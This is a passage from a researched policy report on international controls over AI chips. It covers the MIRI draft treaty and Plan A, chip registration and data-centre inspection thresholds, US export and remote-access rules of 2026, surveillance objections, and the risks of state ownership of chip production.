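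The MIRI team acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk of extinction, and suggest starting with transparency measures that cost less. Leaders seem more interested now. Zee News (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official AI dialogue, though they signed no treaty or chip agreement. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

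The United States may be less willing than China to accept Plan A. Alexander argues that China might welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race, but this gives the United States an obvious reason to refuse. The scenario deals with this problem by assuming that American leaders decide wisely. Krueger also sees the United States as the main obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now favours introducing American rules first and then inviting China to match them. This would give China something concrete to respond to, but critics would ask why the United States should slow down before China has promised anything in return.

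Other governments matter too. The long negotiations over Dutch and Japanese export controls suggest that these governments are more independent than Astral Codex Ten implies when it describes the countries with important chip factories as the United States, China and "client states kept on very short leashes".

Taiwan would be especially awkward because its government would have to let Chinese auditors into TSMC's fabs, while China would not want to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Both might accept inspectors from an international body. Although Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency has inspected its nuclear sites for decades under an arrangement with the United States.

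Countries without chip factories would need a different incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. This would work well while members made nearly all advanced chips, but much less well if a non-member learned to make them.

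Even willing governments would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project plan has no real decision procedures. If Washington thought it was safe to raise the ceiling and Beijing disagreed, the inspectors could not resolve the disagreement. MIRI's two-member council could also deadlock.

### Hidden factories and hidden chips

A secret leading-edge fab would be very hard to build, partly because people would notice so many engineers leaving other companies. A government would find it easier to misuse a known fab by making AI processors on a line it had declared for phone chips. The agreement would therefore have to cover every advanced fab, including those that reported no AI work.

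Existing chips are a bigger problem. Krueger's buybacks would find some of them, but Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures are enough, because each government will suspect the other of hiding chips. Their plan combines sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total, so it would remain even if new chips soon outnumbered the old ones, as critics expect.

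Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Estimates of China's total compute in 2026 range from 2.8 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be 42,000 to 69,000. Even the lower number could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in less than a day. The estimate also looks optimistic given the smuggling figures. If each smuggled chip is roughly equal to an H100, missing about 10 to 15 per cent of them would be enough to exceed the 1.5 per cent.

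The plan's defenders reply that a hidden project would need far more than one such training run. They calculate that a project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of winning, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow America even if the secret project failed. That is a fair objection to the claim that cheating would not be worthwhile, but it does not make the secret project more likely to win.

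### Lost benefits and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. To limit the loss, they would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A decades-long halt could still delay medicines and other discoveries that more capable general models might help produce. Krueger's plan would cause greater losses, because it would remove many of the chips that run today's services.

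Plan A is meant to preserve most of AI's benefits by slowing its development instead of stopping it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander expects the chip rules themselves to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent, and imagines enormous economic growth in the 2030s from AI that remains under human control. The price estimate is plausible, but the growth forecast depends on many other things going right.

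Better algorithms threaten all three plans. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after roughly 15 months, a model trained at MIRI's 10²⁴ limit would match DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times as much compute. After five years, 16 H100s could do the work of about 3,900 today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

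MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research as well as chips, banning work that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They regret having to restrict research but see no alternative.

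Plan A, by contrast, requires companies to publish their research so that every government can see how AI is developing. This would also help potential cheats use their hidden chips more efficiently. The plan mainly addresses this risk by aiming to finish within about a decade, before small clusters become dangerous. If production of phones and computers looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it through tradable permits or require these devices to use chips that cannot train AI. Astral Codex Ten predicts that ordinary growth will bring production to that level in the mid-2030s.

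Krueger's plan would leave less hardware for better algorithms to run on, but he accepts that closing the factories becomes less effective as more chips and better models spread. A new kind of computer could also make controls on today's factories ineffective. One reader of Plan A expects analogue computers to begin spreading between 2030 and 2035 and to become vastly more efficient than current chips. If that happened, the agreement would need a new list of factories to inspect.

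## Private production with registered and inspected data centres

Governments could regulate the data centres where AI chips run instead of the factories that make them. Chipmakers would set their own output and prices. Anyone running a large number of chips together would have to register the site, admit inspectors and show what the chips were doing. No government would need to buy a company, set the industry's output or pay for idle fabs. However, inspectors would have far more to monitor, because a handful of companies make AI chips and thousands use them.

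Such a scheme could combine seven kinds of check.

| Check | What it shows | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who buys or rents the chips | In use, but only for US-controlled chips going abroad |
| Chip registry | How many chips each site has | Proposed |
| Location | Roughly where a chip is | In a US bill that is close to passing |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are really there | Possible with today's methods, but no treaty provides for it |
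| Power and network measurements | Whether chips are busy and how much data they exchange | Easy to take, but unproven as a way to identify training |
| Declared workloads | Whether the chips did what their owner reported | Research stage |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Depends on the design; some could also stop a chip | Research stage, though some components are on sale |

Malaysia plans something close to a national registry. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

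### Registering chips under Article V

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a full registration system. Article V applies to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single rack of Nvidia's newer chips would exceed this threshold. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same task.

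Governments would have 120 days to find every such cluster on their territory and bring it into a declared facility. After that:

- Each government keeps a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
- Owners give 14 days' notice before they move chips, and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until inspectors have certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.
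- Governments may have to merge small sites if there are too many to watch. Inspectors might, for example, need to be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Private owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

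Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 chips register within ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build up their staff, but a dishonest government could use the delay to hide its smaller clusters.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster has to be too slow to reach the upper limit in a reasonable time. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers use to speed up training. In practice it might manage half of that, or 989 trillion. Sixteen of them would perform

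16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. With more precise 16-bit numbers, they run half as fast, so both times double. The earlier figures of 18 days and about five years were based on a slower speed of 400 trillion operations a second.

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore train a small model without the required approval, but training a banned one would be impractical. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

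Larger hidden clusters would be more dangerous. The table combines the same training speed with the team's estimates of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 117 days | Hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
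| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

The worrying clusters have between 100 and a few thousand chips. They could complete a banned training run within days or months, but are small enough to fit into an ordinary commercial building. Governments would depend more on sales records and informers than on satellites to find them.

### Checking what the chips do under Article VII

A register shows where chips are, but not whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a new model. Article VII therefore requires continuous monitoring at every declared site. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and features built into the chips. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off, because that is much easier to verify. Sites with military or other secrets could have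 more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors.

Power use alone is weak evidence of whether a data centre is training AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely that inspectors could identify training this way if a state tried to disguise it.

Limits on network speed look more promising. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its internal numbers. For a model with 100 billion of these numbers, one complete update is about 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take 27 minutes, and training takes many thousands of updates. Chips that answer users send only text, so the same link could serve thousands of people at once.

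The report suggests groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could set this up with small changes to existing equipment and would not need to see code. But 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months without any outside connection, so under MIRI's limits the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need additional checks.

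One such check is to make owners account for their chips' time, to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. The owner logs every job, and inspectors rerun some of them to see whether they get the declared result. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 per cent of the total, so the owner would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time to rule out such a run.

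Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the logged jobs instead of all of them. If 4 per cent of the jobs were false and inspectors reran 100, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.96 to the power of 100, or less than 2 per cent. This assumes that the jobs are about the same size and that a rerun always exposes a false entry. The reruns would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak business or military secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify* calls "a tall order".

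Hardware-enabled mechanisms could automate some of this work. One design adds a secure processor that records what is in the chip's memory or controls which other chips it can connect to. The design also includes a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nvidia already sells chips with "confidential computing", which can restrict a chip to code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Confidential computing may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

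Researchers estimated in 2024 that the more secure designs, able to resist a capable state, would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still thought the best estimate was two to five more years, because they knew of no significant progress. Until such designs are ready, inspectors would have to spend a lot of time inside data centres.

### The export rule of January 2026

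The United States already requires some of these checks for chips it sells to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to reject almost all applications to export advanced AI chips there. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips case by case. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets several conditions besides putting American customers first:

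- **Volume:** the computing power that a company exports to China in any one model of chip can be at most half of what it has shipped to American customers in that model.
- **Customer checks:** the buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give the government a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Trained models:** a buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
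- **Independent testing:** an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared.

The laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they are exported. After that, the government relies heavily on paperwork. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule does not require the Chinese data centre to be inspected or the chips to report their location.

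President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would allow these sales in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The fee is not in the export rule, but the government seems to collect it through a tariff, since it raised tariffs on chips in the same performance class at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, which gives customs officers a chance to collect the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is probably easier to defend in court.

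DeHaven (2026) criticises the administration for granting export permission in exchange for revenue, and wants general rules for every company (*Trump's Personal Investments and Government by Deal*). This revenue also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

The rule currently affects few chips. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

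### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. Quartz (2026) reported that some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance that exports to such subsidiaries need a licence.

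A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

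The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not say, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before delivery, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the limit, and data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Systems that recommend products or social media posts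 are exempt.

Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved. US-based companies are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly.

The American rule and MIRI's draft both rely on checks at data centres, but the American limit depends on who the customer is. An American or French company can use any number of chips for any kind of training. The limit for Chinese customers, 758 H100s, is about 47 times MIRI's. Running at half speed, that many chips would take about 15 days to complete a training run that MIRI's draft would ban everywhere. The rule may keep Chinese developers from renting enough chips to match the leading American models, but it was not meant to slow AI as a whole.

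It may also face a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House has passed the bill, but it is not yet law. BIS now says that rentals to Chinese companies have broken its rules since 2023, a view Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If the courts rejected that view, BIS could still control new deliveries of chips but would have much less power over those already abroad.

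The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says that rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost worldwide, set limits for many countries and let approved data centre operators receive chips under security conditions. Its removal moved the United States further from a general licensing system for data centres. The government also dropped its export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

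### The bills on chip location

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to make exporters use a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version a House committee passed in March lets the department choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal, a regular audit of the buyer's site or something else.

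To produce a location signal, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method reveals only a rough location, which is enough for export control and protects the owner's privacy. It fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

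The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

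The bill is one of three that Congress plans to attach to its annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include all three. Eastland reports that the bills changed very little in the negotiations. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill, which they have done every year for more than half a century.

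Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act will not create a complete registry, because it applies only to chips that go abroad. Rehman also objects that regular audits are easier to cheat than surprise ones, since an owner who knows the inspection date can move things beforehand. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring audits at short notice.

A former congressman argues against all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears that foreign buyers will avoid American chips in the same way. That is less likely while Chinese companies cannot make enough good AI chips for their own market, but the risk would grow if China solved its production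 problems. Buyers may also object more to a chip that someone can switch off from abroad than to one that only reports its location.

### What could defeat the scheme

Monitoring data centres does not cover chips that never reach a monitored one. Smugglers reportedly took 450,000 or more chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for about 28,000 clusters of 16. Location checks would make new chips harder to divert unnoticed, but many older chips would lack them, because governments can add a check through new software only if the owner installs it. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find the existing chips physically.

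Developers could also spread training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites. Training across sites has so far worked only on a small scale, but a ban on large runs would give cheats a strong reason to improve it. MIRI's draft and the American remote-access rule both count linked sites together, but inspectors would still have to find the links.

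Any fixed limit becomes less protective as training needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to provide the same protection. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 do today. The draft's technical body could lower the limits, but each reduction would subject many more owners to the rules and make hidden chips harder to find. MIRI's proposed limits on research are meant to slow the fall in compute requirements.

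Restrictions on training also do nothing about models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more compute than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but ban further training of them above 10²³ FLOP, an amount of compute that 16 H100s could supply in about 73 days.

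Stopping dangerous uses would be harder than stopping new training, because inspectors would have to judge the content of the work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That reason gets weaker as models get better at research. Governments already worry about other dangerous uses. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 because it feared that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. A company cannot reliably add safeguards to a model once other people have the weights.

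### Whether this amounts to mass surveillance

Some critics of Plan A, which would also register and inspect data centres, called its chip rules Orwellian or a "global panopticon". A more careful version of the objection compares chips with uranium. Large amounts of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track the uranium without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors looking for the few dangerous ones could see what everyone else is doing. Whoever ran the system would also control a resource that much of the economy depends on.

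Scott Alexander replies that governments already regulate many industries through registration and inspection without turning into police states. In the United States, factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, have to register and admit inspectors. The rules annoy doctors and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and most people never notice them. Alexander thinks chip regulation would be easier because there are fewer chip factories and larger companies own them.

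He expects the AI chip industry to go from about as regulated as the average American industry to around the 95th percentile. The estimate draws on three guesses, from Alexander, a chip expert and an AI model, of the 75th, 95th and 97th percentiles. Even at the highest of these, the burden would be one that some American industries already bear. Scher and colleagues cite stricter examples: American nuclear power stations each have two resident government inspectors, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless an inspector is present.

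Alexander also argues that the Trump administration quietly introduced comparable chip rules in January 2026 and that none of Plan A's critics complained. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the January rule applies only to companies that choose to sell certain chips to China or Macau, while Plan A would also apply to every large data centre in the United States. The testing laboratory may also check only a sample of the chips, though Alexander implies that it checks them all.

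His reply works well for registration, chip counts and rough location checks. These measures show where a company keeps its equipment but almost nothing about its customers. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, and the police would have no reason to search homes for them.

The objection is much stronger against checks on what the chips are doing. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's draft would require developers to give inspectors access to all their code and training data, which could include medical records or private messages. The draft requires a log of who views the data and bans unauthorised copying, but inspectors would still see the data. Methods that could confirm compliance without revealing the data are not ready.

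Monitoring how people use existing models would be even more intrusive, because it could mean reading their conversations. Alexander answers that companies already do this. For example, OpenAI staff debated whether to warn the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and decided against it. This shows that users have little privacy now, but a government that read the same conversations could arrest people for them. Plan A would improve privacy in this respect by stopping consumer AI services from keeping users' data.

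The critics are also right that a modest scheme could grow. If training keeps getting cheaper, limits written for data centres would eventually apply to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

Alexander concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom in one way, by stopping companies from training new models with public weights after 2030. The plan bans them because nobody can add safeguards to such models later. He doubts the ban would make much difference, since companies may by then be unwilling to give away models that cost billions of dollars to train. Plan A's requirement to publish research is meant to compensate by letting other companies with enough chips build similar models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without this requirement.

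## How state control changes the AI race and the distribution of power

A government can be in more of a hurry to develop AI than companies are, although people who want the state to control AI chips usually assume the opposite. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump opposed a slowdown because the United States was leading China and "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Public ownership of chip factories would have given him more power, even though these industry leaders were calling for more caution.

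### The case for public control

The argument for public control has four premises:

1. Companies gain from moving fast, while other people bear much of the risk.
2. A public owner can accept lower profits in return for safety.
3. An elected government has more right than a company to decide how fast AI advances.
4. A few factories are easier to control than many users.

Companies have a reason to take too much risk, because their shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model a year early, but the early release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion, so they still gain on average.

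A government would count more of the harm from an early release than a company would. Suppose the release would earn $10 billion but cause $100 billion in expected damage, a quarter of it in the government's own country. The government would refuse, because its expected loss of $25 billion would exceed the gain. However, a government also counts benefits that a company ignores. If it valued the military advantage of an early release at $20 billion, the total gain would be $30 billion and it would go ahead. These figures are invented, but a real government's caution would also depend on how much it feared its rivals.

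The executives can call for a slowdown while their companies still have a reason to rush. Each company might like the whole industry to slow down, but it would lose customers if it slowed alone. That is a good argument for a rule that binds all the companies, which a government can make without owning any of them. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress remained divided and inactive.

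A public owner can accept lower profits than a private one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that a single government-run project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches people at every mental task) could set one threshold for pausing without the risk of a less careful company overtaking it. A state-owned chipmaker that supplied every developer could similarly slow them all at once. But foreign developers with their own chips would carry on, and the owner would have to want a slowdown. Trump told TIME (2026) that regulation can put companies out of business. "We're making a lot of money with that industry," he added, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

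Ackerman (2026) makes the argument about democratic rights in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim adds that publicly funded research, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives helped AI develop. Kim's model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that grew out of a government dam and factories that Henry Ford had tried to buy.

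An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to set the pace of AI development for everyone. But that claim comes from elections and laws, and does not depend on owning chip factories. Voters can also choose leaders who want to go faster, and people in other countries share the risk without having a vote.

Factories are easier to control than users if the aim is to limit how many chips exist, but owning a factory does little to stop customers from misusing chips after delivery. Control of the chip supply also lets a government slow dangerous work, though a bad government could use it to cut off its opponents.

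### Whether a government would race harder

A government might take control of chip production to win the AI race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of three risks in such a race: a rival might win, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of AI altogether.

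War can start because governments misjudge who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win a conflict. Counting chips would give each side a better idea of the other's strength, but only if they let each other check. Secret state-owned factories would make that strength harder to judge.

Experts disagree about whether China is already racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on getting there first, so an American sprint could prompt it to start racing. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, say the race is under way. They cite a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. They value the plan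 at $275 billion, based on what the money buys in China. At market exchange rates it is worth about $137 billion, which better indicates how many foreign chips it could buy. Either way, spending on data centres is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because ordinary AI services need them too.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as developing AI mainly to get there before others. A government with that aim avoids rules that would slow its own developers. Harris and Harris argue that trying to lead is justified because a longer lead leaves more time to work out how to control superintelligence.

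A bigger lead in the AI race only helps if the leader uses the extra time. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging Western countries' AI projects into one. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. China might also try to slow the project down by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off most of the world's AI chips. Forethought concludes that the overall effect on racing is unclear.

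State control may be a result of the AI race as well as a cause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry pushes governments towards closer involvement in AI, while mistrust blocks the checks that would let them cooperate. The objection that state control worsens the race is therefore much stronger against a government that buys factories to get more chips for itself than against a cap that rivals can inspect.

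### Power over every company that needs chips

If the Pentagon had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the company could have challenged the order in court. A government that owned the chip supply could instead have delayed chip deliveries to Anthropic's suppliers and blamed a shortage.

Private ownership also concentrates power. TSMC, for example, already decides which chip designers get scarce capacity. But it has a commercial reason to serve customers it dislikes, and it lacks a government's power to arrest them.

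Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who ran a superintelligence project might have more power than any leader in history. Controlling a chip factory would give less power, because the owner could deny others chips but would still need developers to turn them into AI. The danger would be greatest if the same government ran both the factories and the only advanced AI project. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that the institution in charge of a single dominant project would matter enormously, and that several projects could spread much of the power. Forethought also tentatively opposes a single Western project because it would concentrate power.

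The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is particularly worried about the threat to free speech if officials with a stake in AI companies influence what the models can say. It cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Carr could do this because broadcasters need licences, even though the government owned none of their shares. Requiring a licence to buy chips could give officials similar influence over AI companies, even without public ownership.

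### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it taxes them. The American federal government takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profit, so a safety rule that reduced Nvidia's taxable profit by $10 billion would cost the government $2.1 billion in tax revenue.

| Government's stake in Nvidia | Lost tax | Lost share of after-tax profit | Total public loss |
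|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion | – | $2.1 billion |
| 9.9 per cent, as at Intel | $2.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 50 per cent, as in the Sanders bill | $2.1 billion | $4.0 billion | $6.1 billion |

A small stake adds little to the conflict of interest, while the Sanders bill would almost triple it. The political effect might be greater than one would expect from these amounts, because a president can boast about a rising share price more easily than about tax receipts.

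The conflict of interest may extend to AI developers. When asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview, he named the Justice Department and the FBI as the "guardrail" against companies that do bad things. If the government took stakes, the president would oversee both the shares and the prosecutors whose cases might reduce their value. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for accepting public stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

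Regulators can become too friendly with companies even without owning shares. The R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that set American airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only good solution was to abolish it. A chip regulator might similarly protect Nvidia and TSMC from newcomers because a few large companies are easier to deal with.

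### Permission and useful discovery

The R Street Institute's main economic argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Markets let many people test their ideas, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. If developers needed government approval to get chips for an untested idea, they would have to convince officials that it deserved them.

This argument is stronger for chip users than for chipmakers. Few newcomers can afford to build an advanced chip factory under any system, but a student or small company can have a good idea that needs only a few hundred chips.

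Requiring approval only for purchases of more than 1,000 chips would limit the research lost to state control. At the H100's price, a buyer could spend about $40 million without approval. Officials would have to stop large companies from splitting their orders to stay under the threshold, and some important discoveries would still need more chips. Supporters of a slowdown accept losing some of these discoveries because they think the most dangerous ones also need a lot of computing power.

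### A national project, a wartime partnership or private markets

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could run a national superintelligence project. They want purchase guarantees for companies such as Intel and Amkor to encourage a domestic supply of packaged AI chips. They also want the United States to work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments to protect ASML and other suppliers from spies and saboteurs. They argue that if the project relied on chips from Taiwan and South Korea, the United States would in effect become responsible for defending TSMC and SK Hynix.

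The emphasis on packaging comes from an estimate of what TSMC's first Arizona fab could make. Harris and Harris multiply 20,000 wafers a month by 60 H100s per wafer and assume that 80 per cent work, which gives about 11.5 million H100s a year. That 80 per cent yield looks optimistic for such large chips, but even 45 per cent would give about 6.5 million. TSMC could package about 11 million H100s a year, but nearly all of its packaging lines were in Taiwan.

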